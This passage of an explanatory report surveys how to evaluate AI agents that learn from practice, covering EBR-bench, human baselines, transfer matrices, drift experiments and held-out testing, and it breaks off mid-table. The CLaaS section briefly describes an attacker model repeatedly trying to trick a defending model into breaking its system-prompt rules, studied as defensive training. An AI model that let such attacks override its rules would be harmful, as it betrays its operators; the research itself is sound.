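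The July results came from only one to three runs per model. That was enough to rule out rapid improvement towards the expert's score, but a gain of one or two objectives could easily have gone undetected.

### Ten playthroughs minus two

At the end of July, Epoch increased the number of runs to at least ten per model and added a control. Some agents got only two playthroughs, both scored, with instructions to do as well as possible immediately. The learning score is then

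learning score = best of the last 2 playthroughs in a run of 10 − best of 2 in a run of 2

Like the gain over a stateless copy, this score largely removes starting skill, but the agent is not reset during the short run, so it can take notes in its first playthrough and use them in its second. The learning score therefore measures the value of eight extra playthroughs and leaves out what an agent learns from its first few hours with the game.

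Taking the better of two scores adds a complication. If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the better of two independent scores is on average

μ + σ/√π ≈ μ + 0.56σ

Suppose practice makes an agent's play steadier without changing its mean, so that σ falls from 4 objectives to 2. Its learning score would be about −1.1. An agent that became more erratic with an unchanged mean would appear to have learned. Also reporting the mean of the two scored playthroughs would reveal both cases.

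### An outside audit and its effect

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version. The auditors praised the game as a test of play but were less satisfied with it as a test of learning, concluding that it "may measure continual learning" but that its setup failed to bring out what the models could do. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed in August.

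Most of the criticism concerned how agents keep what they learn. Agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Generality Labs suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and timing compactions to fall between stages of the game. Epoch declined all three because it considers keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It found the argument for one shared compaction method compelling, but kept each company's own method because customers would normally use that one.

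These decisions make sense if the benchmark is meant to show how a model performs with a simple harness. But an agent with a flat curve on EBR-bench might still learn with a harness that helped it organize its notes, so the title of the July report was broader than its evidence.

Epoch responded only in part to a request for tests without notes or compaction. Models compact their context several times in a single playthrough, so Epoch considered it impractical to switch either off. It pointed instead to the short control runs, in which an agent has far less opportunity to use its notes. But this control can't separate the effect of notes from that of compaction summaries, because the control runs and the runs they are compared with include both.

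The auditors also asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch had started running 18-playthrough tests alongside its usual ten-playthrough ones, but stopped in September because the extra eight made too little difference to justify the cost. Most models at the time had learned little from ten playthroughs either, which weakens that result. A model that does learn might benefit more from the other eight.

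### How much context to keep

The point at which compaction starts mattered a great deal. In August, Epoch compared a threshold of 250,000 tokens with one near the limit of each model's context window (about 90% of the window for most models). The last column shows the published percentages converted into objectives.

| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
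| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

This setting affected the performance of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 about as much as the first strategy guide did, but a change that helped one model hurt the other. Any single threshold would therefore have put one of them at a disadvantage.

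For a while, Epoch ran every model at both thresholds and published the better result. This was fairer to models with different needs, but it also pushed scores up slightly, because the better of two noisy results is more likely to be a lucky one. Since September, Epoch has used 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series, which compacts at 90% of its window. This saves money, but a new model that needs more context would now score too low without anyone noticing.

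The threshold can distort a learning score as well as a raw score. A run of ten playthroughs has many more compactions than a run of two, so a setting that loses useful details would probably harm the longer run more. The model would then seem to learn less than it can.

### Fifteen people with the same rules

Between mid-July and mid-August, 15 people played under conditions close to the agents'. Epoch recruited them from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A score of 10 or more earned a 25% bonus, and a score of 15 or more doubled the bonus. They played on a text-based website built on the agents' game engine, with some colour and layout to make it bearable. Epoch discouraged them from looking for help online.

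They could also take ten playthroughs, with the last two scored. Anyone who wanted to stop early had to declare in advance that the next two would count, so nobody could wait for a lucky score and then stop.

Two people dropped out early, and Epoch excluded them. If they left because they were doing badly, the average of the remaining 13 is too high. The best participant completed all 21 objectives. The benchmark page now shows only the average and the top result as reference lines, and refers readers to a social media thread for the rest.

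People's learning scores need a different formula, because a person who has played ten times can't forget the game and start again:

human learning score = best of the last 2 playthroughs − best of the first 2 in the same run

The human formula takes its starting score from playthroughs that did not count, which people may have spent exploring, whereas the agents' starting score comes from runs in which every playthrough counted. Suppose somebody who could have completed 6 objectives from the start explores instead and completes 4. If that person later reaches 12, the human formula gives a learning score of 8, but the agents' formula would have given 6.

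Epoch acknowledges that this may inflate people's scores, but expects the effect to be small. The game is hard enough that early scores would be low anyway, and a review of the transcripts found no one who treated the first playthroughs as throwaways. Still, a person can work seriously at learning the game without trying hard to score well.

Some participants already knew Earthborne Rangers, which biases the comparison the other way. They had less to learn, so they probably improved less than complete beginners would have. People who stopped early also had less practice than the agents.

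Epoch could make a fairer comparison with data it already has. Agents in a ten-playthrough run are also told that the first eight don't count, so Epoch could apply the human formula to them. It could also randomly assign human beginners to two or ten playthroughs and compare the groups. That would reproduce the agents' control exactly, but would require far more than 13 people because individuals differ so much in skill.

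### The card that GPT-6 Astra exploited

Earlier models had scored low, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed every objective in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the benchmark's developers. The card let it bypass much of the game, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Those earlier models had used the same card without identifying how powerful it was.

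On 22 September, Epoch banned the card and removed it from the reference materials. Epoch argued that the benchmark should measure how well a model learns a complex game, and that a run decided by "one weird trick" can't measure this. The ban also gave models room to improve again, because a model that completes all 21 objectives in its first two playthroughs can't have a learning score above zero.

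There are also good arguments against the ban. The card was part of the published game, and the best human participant had used it in the same way. Finding a strategy that everybody else missed is impressive learning, even if it helps with no other game. Epoch also changed the rules only after a model had succeeded under the old ones. If it does this whenever a model finds a shortcut, the benchmark will reward only the kinds of strategy its designers had in mind.

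It is also unclear how much of Astra's result came from practice. An agent might notice the card's power while reading the card list, before playing, or discover it after several failed playthroughs. Either route would produce a perfect score at the end of a long run, but only the second would produce a high learning score.

Banning the card affects comparisons with older results and with people. Epoch tested several leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so it left most older results unchanged. That seems reasonable for models that never understood the card, but the reasoning doesn't apply to people, who played in July and August, when the card was still legal. The top human score of 21 therefore comes from an easier version of the game than new models play.

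Epoch still plans to test each new model separately with the card allowed. Publishing both results would be best, because readers could then tell whether a model had learned more of the game or had only found a trick that depends on the card. In a third planned test, a head agent can send up to four subagents to play at the same time. Epoch added this test to see whether the subagents would try a wider range of strategies than a single agent, which tends to repeat itself.

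### Learning scores in October and after

When the auditors reviewed the benchmark in July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch had reported that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than in a run of two. Other leading models gained two to three.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This finding is more recent than the October scores, since Google had only just released Neon when Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reviewed it on 18 November.

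The two results seem to conflict, because a gain of five objectives out of 21 is substantial and Opus 5.5 should therefore have been the first. One possible explanation is that its gain came from a non-standard setting, such as the test with subagents or the one with the card allowed. The other models' gains of two to three objectives may have been too small to count as substantial.

The two results may also measure different things. The October scores compare long runs with short ones, while an improvement "over 10 playthroughs" could mean the rise within a single run, as in the human formula. An agent that explores freely at first and focuses on scoring at the end would show a steep rise within its run, even if it could have scored nearly as well at the start. Comparing the November models with Opus 5.5 would require both measures for all four models in the same setting.

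The comparison with people depends on the same choice. If Ou used the short control runs for the models and the first two playthroughs for people, the difference in formulas probably favours people, and the models may have learned even more, relative to people, than the title suggests. The card could also favour people, because a person who discovered it partway through would have gained a lot from practice, while the newest models couldn't use it in the standard setting. If Ou applied the human formula to both, most of the bias from the formulas would disappear.

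The models have caught up with people in level of play as well as in how much they gain. Epoch reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average, and have occasionally matched the best. The increase since July is much too large to come from the compaction setting alone. The rise in learning scores is better evidence of learning than the rise in raw scores, because each learning score compares runs of the same model.

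### How choices change with practice

EBR-bench measures the result of each playthrough. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) instead measured the quality of individual moves, which can improve long before a player starts to win. They recorded 709 games played by 32 people and compared them with games played by four kinds of agent that rewrite their own strategies or memories after each game.

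In each of the three games, the most obvious move is often a bad one. In Othello, played here on a small board, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few legal moves later. In Four in a Row, they extend or block the most visible line and miss threats that take several moves to develop. In CircleCat, the player builds walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. Beginners build right next to the cat, even though a wall further away might close several escape routes at once.

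For every position, a program rates each legal move. The measure called greedy trap avoidance uses only positions where the obvious move is clearly worse than the best one, and counts how often the player finds something better than the obvious move. A second measure, greedy value difference, also takes into account how much better the chosen move is. It converts each rating V into a share of the total,

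P(move) = e^(V(move)/τ) / (sum of e^(V/τ) over all legal moves)

where τ controls how strongly the shares favour the best moves. The measure is the average of P(chosen move) − P(obvious move). Suppose three moves have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, the obvious move is the one rated 0, and τ is 1. The shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A player who finds the best move gets 0.58, and one who finds the middle move gets 0.15, although both have avoided the trap.

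People's choices improved mostly within their first ten games. All 12 people who played Four in a Row chose the best column more often in their last three games than in their first three. If each person had an even chance of improving by luck, all 12 would improve in about one in 4,000 studies. The evidence is weaker for some other measures. For example, only 7 of the 11 Othello players got better at keeping their own options open while restricting their opponent's, and at least that many would improve by luck in more than a quarter of studies.

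Win rates barely reflected what people learned. The median person's win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0% in Othello and at 20% in CircleCat.

The agents sometimes chose better moves for a while, but then returned to worse ones. Their notes often contained the right idea. One agent had written that it should close off escape routes shared by several paths, yet it let the cat escape through the top edge. It then lengthened its strategy text by about a tenth, but in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell. Guo and colleagues conclude that such agents learn to describe a strategy more easily than to carry it out, which is consistent with the small effect of Epoch's first strategy guide.

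Their evidence that people learn more steadily than agents is weaker. The human curve is a median over 9 to 12 players, while each agent's curve appears to come from a single sequence of games, so the agents would look more erratic even if they learned just as steadily. Guo and colleagues note that individual people's results also varied a lot. Running each agent several times would make the comparison fairer.

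*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares people and agents on a different set of unfamiliar games, with 21 to 30 people per game and the same interface for both. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, consecutive sequences of actions were more similar for agents (0.66 on average) than for people (0.54). After a disappointing attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, and agents 22% of the time. Some of that difference may be because people's earlier records were lower and so easier to beat.

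The same habit could explain why agents on EBR-bench kept choosing the same deck. The habit is not always a weakness, because agents did better than the best people in games that required long sequences of actions or precise calculation. In one game about discovering hidden rules, the agents wrote programs to test their guesses, while some people tested less in later attempts or stopped testing. Those people may have scored lower partly because they grew tired of investigating.

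## Testing whether learning carries over to held-out tasks

EBR-bench scores an agent on the game it has practised, so even a high learning score doesn't show whether the agent would play another card game better or manage limited resources better in other work. To find out, an evaluator has to test the system on held-out tasks before and after practice. The test should cover several kinds of task, because practice on one kind can make a system worse at another.

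### The transfer matrix

The results of such a test fit into a table called a transfer matrix. The evaluator divides the task stream into blocks, each with practice tasks from one group, and sets aside held-out tasks for every group. A frozen copy of the system attempts all the held-out tasks before any learning and again after each block. Each round of tests adds a row to the matrix, with a score for every group, including those the system has not practised yet.

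Here is an invented matrix for System B, the weak planner from the first table. Each row is a capability profile at one checkpoint, and each column shows one group's scores through the whole stream. Scores in bold are for the group the system has just practised.

| Checkpoint | Planning | Long documents | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 35 | 60 | 95 | 63.3 |
| After the planning block | **60** | 63 | 93 | 72.0 |
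| After the long-documents block | 52 | **74** | 94 | 73.3 |
| After the coding block | 48 | 70 | **96** | 71.3 |

The columns show that System B gained 11 points on long documents in the second block, but lost 8 of the 25 points it had gained in planning. The averages hide these changes and make it look as if System B learned a lot from the first block and almost nothing afterwards.

### Forward and backward transfer

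Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used this matrix to define two measures that later work has adapted in many ways. Let R[i, j] be the score on group j after block i, let b[j] be the score on group j before any learning, and let T be the number of groups. Then

backward transfer = average of R[T, j] − R[j, j] over all groups except the last

forward transfer = average of R[j−1, j] − b[j] over all groups except the first

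Backward transfer compares a group's score at the end of the stream with its score right after its own block. For System B it is ((48 − 60) + (70 − 74)) / 2 = −8. In the older literature, a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer compares a group's score just before its block with its score at the start of the stream. For System B it is ((63 − 60) + (94 − 95)) / 2 = +1, so earlier blocks barely helped with later ones.

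Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small neural networks from scratch, so their baseline b was the accuracy of an untrained network. For an agent built on a trained language model, the natural baseline is the agent's score before the stream begins. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also suggested testing more than once per block, which adds rows to the results matrix and turns each column into a learning curve.

A programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, needed measures that worked across drones, self-driving cars and the strategy game StarCraft. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, therefore defined both kinds of transfer as ratios:

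transfer = score after learning another group / score before learning it

A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio has no units, so results from different domains can be compared. But a rise from 10 to 20 gives a ratio of 2 and a rise from 80 to 90 gives 1.13, although both are ten points. The ratio is also undefined when the starting score is zero. Baker and colleagues measured forgetting over a whole lifetime with a difference, called performance maintenance, where a negative value means loss.

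One case study compared two image classifiers for household robots. The first learned 1.6 times as efficiently as a network trained on a single group, and the second 3.4 times. Performance maintenance was −0.4 for the first and −20.8 for the second, so the more efficient learner forgot far more. Forward transfer was about 1 for both, which means that learning earlier groups didn't help either classifier learn new ones.

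### Four kinds of drift

The most detailed use of the matrix with language-model agents comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* They built four streams, each of which changes in a different way:

- **Topic drift:** the agent answers questions about three databases in turn, on Formula 1, a programmers' forum and thrombosis patients. The work stays the same, but each database has its own layout and conventions.
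- **Workflow drift:** the tools stay the same, but the right behaviour changes. In the first group, BFCL-Miss, users leave out details and the agent has to ask for them. In the second, BFCL-Base, users supply everything, and the agent loses marks for asking.
- **Domain drift:** the agent moves from simulated science experiments to BFCL-Base and then to the Formula 1 database.
- **Compound drift:** two databases come first, followed by BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base.

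Each block has 50 practice tasks. After each block, Chen and colleagues froze the agent and tested it on 50 held-out tasks per group (90 for the science experiments), with eight attempts at each. After each practice task, the agent was told whether it had succeeded, but it was never told which group a task belonged to or when a new block began.

All agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights and differed only in how they updated their harness. ReasoningBank stores a lesson from each completed task and retrieves the one whose source task is most similar to the new task. GEPA rewrites a section of strategy advice in the system prompt, the instructions that precede every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory files, skills and control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks from the current block.

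Let A[t, k] be the held-out accuracy on group k after t practice tasks, and B[k] the accuracy before learning. The measures are then

terminal advantage = average over groups of A[end of stream, k] − B[k]

plasticity = average over groups of A[end of k's block, k] − B[k]

interference with k = average of max(0, B[k] − A[t, k]) over the checkpoints before k's block

forgetting of k = max(0, A[end of k's block, k] − A[end of stream, k])

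Stability is minus the sum of average interference and average forgetting, so zero is the best possible value. (In Continual Learning Bench, "stability" is instead the gain on the first task after conditions change.) The table gives both measures in percentage points.

| Drift | ReasoningBank: plasticity | stability | GEPA: plasticity | stability | Meta-Harness: plasticity | stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
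| Topic | +0.7 | −1.1 | +1.7 | −4.8 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Workflow | +8.5 | −4.8 | +11.0 | −6.5 | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Domain | +1.1 | −0.4 | +4.7 | −2.4 | +4.2 | −3.1 |
| Compound | +3.1 | −1.4 | +7.5 | −3.3 | +2.9 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **+3.3** | **−1.9** | **+6.2** | **−4.3** | **+2.2** | **−2.1** |

The average terminal advantage was +3.7 for GEPA, +2.5 for ReasoningBank and +1.4 for Meta-Harness. All three therefore ended better than they began, although none gained more than 0.3 points on topic drift.

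Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods lose stability as they gain plasticity. The pattern is clear for GEPA, but some of it comes from the formulas for the two measures. The score at the end of a group's own block counts towards both plasticity and forgetting, so a lucky result there raises both. A system that learns nothing in a block also has no gains from that block to forget. Meta-Harness looks very stable on topic drift because its validation check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without that check, its stability there fell from −0.3 to −3.1.

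The stability measure also leaves out improvements. Under GEPA, the advantage on the science experiments rose from 4.7 points after the block of those tasks to 7.5 points at the end of the stream. This is positive backward transfer, but the formula counts it as zero forgetting.

### GEPA and the missing details

GEPA's result on BFCL-Miss in the workflow stream shows how much a final score can hide. After its own block, accuracy was 15.5 points above the starting level. After the BFCL-Base block, it was only 2.5 points above, so

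forgetting = 15.5 − 2.5 = 13.0

GEPA learned the task well and then lost five-sixths of the gain. An evaluator who tested only at the end would report a small gain and might conclude that GEPA can hardly learn this kind of task.

The agent's behaviour changed in the same way. Before learning, agents asked for missing details in roughly 5% of BFCL-Miss attempts. After the first block, GEPA's agent asked in 29.8%. Asking was a mistake in the second block, so GEPA rewrote its advice to tell the agent to call the tools directly, and the rate on BFCL-Miss fell to 11.2%. Chance in the test can't explain the 13-point drop in score, because each score comes from 400 attempts. But repeating the test doesn't repeat the learning, and another run of GEPA might write different advice.

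The three methods finished this stream with nearly the same average and quite different profiles:

| Advantage over the starting score | BFCL-Miss, after its own block | BFCL-Miss, at the end | BFCL-Base, at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 | +4.8 |

### Why shared edits and retrieval fail differently

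GEPA and Meta-Harness write to instructions that apply to every task, so a rule that suits one group also affects groups that the agent has not reached. In the compound stream, the agent worked on 100 database tasks before its first BFCL task. By then, GEPA's instructions included advice to inspect the available data and test every query before answering. On BFCL-Miss, this advice encouraged the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user, and accuracy was 6.8 points below the starting level.

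Shared instructions can also lose old lessons when the method makes room for new ones. When the compound stream moved from databases to BFCL-Miss, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one of 1,034 characters. By the end of the stream, the agent had lost its four-point gain on the Formula 1 database. In the domain stream, however, GEPA kept all six sections on science experiments word for word and added new ones below them, and no group lost accuracy after its block.

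ReasoningBank never overwrites an old lesson, but it can retrieve the wrong one because it always supplies the nearest stored lesson, even if that lesson has little to do with the task. Before a group's block begins, every lesson it retrieves for that group comes from other kinds of tasks. Accuracy on BFCL-Miss fell by as much as 3.2 points when one database lesson was added to each task.

Once every group has its own lessons, retrieval works well for groups that look different. In the domain stream, no task retrieved a lesson from another domain after its own block, and forgetting was zero. Retrieval fails in the workflow stream because requests with and without missing details look almost identical. The average similarity between a BFCL-Miss request and its nearest match (where 1 means identical) was 0.837 within its own group and 0.840 in BFCL-Base. By the end of the stream, 52% of BFCL-Miss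 tasks retrieved a lesson from BFCL-Base, and accuracy on BFCL-Miss had fallen by 8 points since its own block. A rule that ignored distant matches would have prevented the retrieval of database lessons, but no similarity threshold can separate BFCL-Miss from BFCL-Base.

Chen and colleagues found that mixing the groups in the compound stream did not solve both problems, even though the agent kept practising all of them. ReasoningBank's terminal advantage changed little, from +2.8 to +2.3, but GEPA's fell from +5.8 to +0.9 because the groups still competed for space in one prompt. The routers that Philip and colleagues tested on mixed streams address this weakness by giving each kind of work its own memory.

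### How far away the held-out tasks are

"Held-out" only means that the system never learned from a task. The task can still be almost identical to one it did learn from, so an evaluator should also state how different the two sets are. Suppose a system has practised planning delivery routes in one city:

| Distance | Example of a held-out task | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Other routes in the same city and the same format | The system did more than memorise answers |
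| New surface form | A similar routing problem, described in an email instead of a table | It recognises the problem when it looks different |
| New environment | Routes in another city, with different software and rules | Its method does not depend on local facts |
| New domain | A timetable for a laboratory's experiments | Its planning has improved more generally |

**New items.** Even this short distance can separate two systems with the same overall gain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, applied four methods of improving a harness to two harnesses and two benchmarks, which gave 16 improved agents. On 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, two of the methods raised the success rate of the same agent by 5.4 and 5.2 points. The published figures can be converted into the gain on each part of the benchmark:

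| Method | Practice tasks (50) | Tasks for choosing a version (20) | Held-out tasks (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | about +7 | about +4 | about +4 |
| HyperAgents | about +7 | about +8 | about 0 |

The HyperAgents gain looks entirely limited to the tasks used for learning, although with 27 held-out tasks, some of the difference between the methods may be due to chance. Success on held-out tasks rose for ten of the 16 agents.

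*HarnessBank* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On six benchmarks, the held-out gains were 65% to 148% as large as the training gains. This percentage is a useful estimate of how much of a gain is general, but *HarnessBank* warns that it becomes unreliable when the training gain is small.

Improvement on held-out tasks also depends on what the system learns from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, let agents learn only from their failures, without telling them that they had failed. With their new notes, the agents solved some of those tasks on a retry but rarely improved on unseen tasks. One reason was that the agents turned narrow observations into general rules. For instance, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". Learning from successful attempts produced larger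 gains on unseen tasks.

**New surface form.** This test needs tasks that look different from the practice tasks but call for the same procedure. In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such procedures in records of earlier attempts at research, programming and office tasks. Language models extracted 7,326 descriptions of useful steps. Three models then judged which descriptions meant the same operation, and experts settled their disagreements, which resulted in 170 distinct procedures. Gao and colleagues split the tasks so that each of the 267 test tasks shares at least one procedure with a practice task but is not a copy of it.

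**New environment.** Wang and colleagues also tested their agents on different benchmarks of the same general kind. Four agents built on one of the harnesses had practised on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of coding tasks, and all four improved on its held-out tasks. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, their success rates fell by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but three of the four solved more tasks at least once in eight attempts than before practising. Whether the learning carried over therefore depends on which score matters to the user.

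Practice can unexpectedly produce larger gains in a new domain than in the one practised. In *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, agents that practised customer-relationship work gained 2.6 points in that domain and 5.9 points in finance. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), a research agent called EvoScientist practised on chemistry and gained 0.2% in chemistry and 7.3% in physics.

Such results seem less remarkable when one reads the matrix by column, comparing gains in the same field after different kinds of practice. EvoScientist and another agent both improved in physics after practice in any of four sciences. Finance scores likewise rose 6.5 points after practice on business-resource software. Physics and finance may simply be easy to improve in, perhaps because the agents had an avoidable habit there that any practice would correct. For example, one lesson from chemistry was to check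 a model under conditions like those of the final scoring, which helps in any science. These gains are real and general, but they don't show that chemistry has a special connection to physics.

### EvoCowork: separate sets for feedback, selection and the final test

Many methods produce several versions of a harness and keep the best, and the evaluator can't use the same tasks to choose a version and to judge it. The chosen version may have won partly by luck on those tasks, so its score there is too high on average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, separate the stages with a benchmark of 240 office tasks:

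| Set | Tasks | What the learning method can see |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 90 tasks on presentations, documents or spreadsheets | The agent's attempts, its scores and detailed comments |
| Selection | 30 tasks of the same kinds | Only an overall score, for a limited number of versions |
| Final, same kinds of file | 60 tasks | Nothing |
| Final, cross-office | 60 tasks that combine several kinds of file | Nothing |

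Tasks that share a source document or template always go into the same set, so the agent can't see a familiar spreadsheet in the final test. The cross-office tasks test whether an agent that has practised each kind of file separately can make several files agree, such as a workbook and the report that quotes it. This is slightly different from testing it on a new domain.

Liu and colleagues tested two methods with the model GLM 5.3. ACE adds rules to a playbook. AHE, which Wang and colleagues also studied, edits the prompt, the tools and the code that runs the agent. The table shows the change from the original harness on a 100-point scale.

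| Method | Selection | Final, same kinds of file | Final, cross-office | All final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +7.55 | +4.90 | +0.03 | +2.46 |
| AHE | −7.03 | +2.64 | −1.72 | +0.46 |

ACE's overall gain of 2.46 points comes entirely from the kinds of file it had practised. The selection scores overstated ACE's gain and showed AHE's change with the wrong sign, so they would have been a poor substitute for the final test.

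To estimate the noise, Liu and colleagues ran the original harness a second time on the cross-office tasks, and its score changed by 0.37 points. They point out that AHE's loss is almost five times as large. But two runs can be close by luck, so the usual difference between runs may be much greater than 0.37 points. Each method also went through its learning process only once. The safest reading is that neither method produced a clear cross-office gain.

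A bug probably also explains much of AHE's loss on the cross-office tasks. One of AHE's edits added a check for whether the agent had finished, and the check crashed in 31 of the 120 final attempts. On the other 89 tasks, AHE scored 6.4 points higher than the original harness, and on the cross-office tasks among them, 4.9 points higher. These figures are too favourable to AHE because the check crashed only after the model had made a formatting error, so leaving out the crashes removes attempts in which AHE's agent had already made a mistake but keeps the original harness's attempts with mistakes.

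ACE had no such bug, but one of its failures shows that a correct lesson may not help. Its playbook included advice to create files early and leave time to submit them. On a meal-planning task that required five files, the agent used up its token budget after four and scored zero, although the original harness had produced all five.

### CLaaS: a matrix for changing weights

The same matrix works for systems that learn by changing their weights. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model while it was in use. The model had to obey several rules in its system prompt while another model tried to trick it into breaking them. The attacker had three attempts per scenario and adapted to feedback after each one. Without training, the defending model resisted in 27.2% of scenarios.

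Fallah and colleagues divided 100 scenarios into five sets of 20 and saved a checkpoint after the model had trained on each set. They then tested every checkpoint on every set, which gives a matrix of five rows and five columns. With M[j, k] for the success rate on set k after training on set j, and K for the last set, they report

forward = average of M[j, k] over all cells where set k comes after set j

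forgetting = average over all sets but the last of (highest M[j, k] from set k's own training onwards) − M[K, k]

final = average of M[K, k] over all sets

| Method | Forward | Forward minus 27.2 | Forgetting | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in context, no training | 28.3 | +1.1 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | +9.8 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | +10.4 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | +34.0 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

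The last three rows are training algorithms. REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from a pass-or-fail result. SDPO also uses written feedback. It trains the model towards the answers that a slowly updated copy of the model gives after reading the feedback.

The "forward" column reports the success rate on unseen scenarios, not the gain from learning. The model scored 27.2 before it had learned anything, so keeping examples in context, which scored 28.3, added only about one point, while SDPO added 34. Comparing only the success rates would make keeping examples in context look almost half as good as SDPO.

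Only the forward score comes from held-out scenarios. By the end, the model had trained on all five sets, so the final score of 75.2 mixes local and general gains, even though the attacker wrote new messages for each test. All 100 scenarios belong to one category of a single benchmark, so the held-out scenarios are new items of the same kind. Fallah and colleagues give good evidence that weight updates can teach a general defence against this kind of attack. They did not test whether the model still writes code or solves mathematics problems as well as before. Such a test matters more for a method that changes weights than for one that keeps notes, because nobody can switch off the weight changes for unrelated tasks.

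Their result also contrasts with the launch results of Continual Learning Bench, where plain context did well. An agent in that benchmark could reuse facts about one database, whereas each of their scenarios had its own combination of rules, so an example of an earlier attack often didn't apply.

### What a null result can and cannot show

When practice produces no gain on held-out tasks, the learning may have been limited to the practiced tasks. Several other explanations fit the same result, and an evaluator can check most of them.

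A system may show no gain on held-out tasks because those tasks offered nothing to improve. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The same approach produced no gain on a set of airline tasks, where success was already at 73% or more and the remaining tasks no longer contained the kind of failure the memory could correct.

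The system may also never have used what it had learned. The agent consulted most versions of that memory on at least 78 of the 86 tasks. It consulted one version on none of them, and that was the only version that brought no improvement. Without a log of when the agent consulted its memory, the lesson in that version would have seemed useless, when in fact the agent had never read it.

Gains and losses can cancel out. All 16 agents in the study by Wang and colleagues solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved in eight attempts, and failed every time on others that the original had solved. One agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10, which is a small net change, but a user who depended on one of the lost tasks would notice the loss. Some of this turnover is chance, since a task that an agent solves once in eight attempts can easily go unsolved in another eight.

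The best safeguard against misreading a null result is a positive control, in which evaluators give the agent something that should help and check that it does. Gao and colleagues wrote out the procedures they had identified and supplied the relevant ones for each test task. Performance improved in all four domains, so the practice tasks contained useful lessons and the agent could apply them. None of the three automatic learning methods improved results in every combination of model and harness. Their failures must therefore come from how they extracted, stored or retrieved the lessons. The control sets a high standard, though, because its procedures came from a process that had access to the correct answers, while an automatic method has to find the right procedure for each task by itself.

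Zhao and colleagues separated two of these causes by removing every incorrect note from the agents' memories and testing again. In four of five cases, the agents still succeeded no more often on held-out tasks than they did with no notes. Wrong lessons therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the correct ones were too closely tied to the tasks they came from.

The strength of a null result also depends on the size of the test. With 60 held-out tasks, one attempt at each before and after practice, and a success rate near 50%, a measured gain of zero is compatible with a true gain or loss of well over ten points. A larger test with a working positive control can support a stronger claim, such as that practice improved planning by no more than three points on tasks at a stated distance from the practice tasks. That result would still apply only to the method and amount of practice tested,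 and the same system might transfer more after longer or more varied practice.

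## Separating real improvement from noise, task order and repeated use of the test

Many reported gains for adapting systems are only a few points and come from a single run through the task stream. A second run would produce a different score because the agent would make different choices and write different notes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these differences in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They also shuffled the tasks, which turned a small gain into a larger loss.

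### Two memory methods, repeated and shuffled

The team at the software company Salesforce tested two methods that keep the model's weights fixed. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes short procedures from successful attempts and shows the agent all of them on every later task. ReasoningBank, the retrieval method from the drift experiments, also learns from failures. After each task, both methods received the true outcome, success or failure.

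The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and worked through three sets of web tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a map and the code platform GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also involve images, and SCUBA has 267 tasks in customer-management software. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Where a cell has two numbers, each comes from a different shuffled order of the tasks.

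| | No memory | AWM, default order | AWM, shuffled | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
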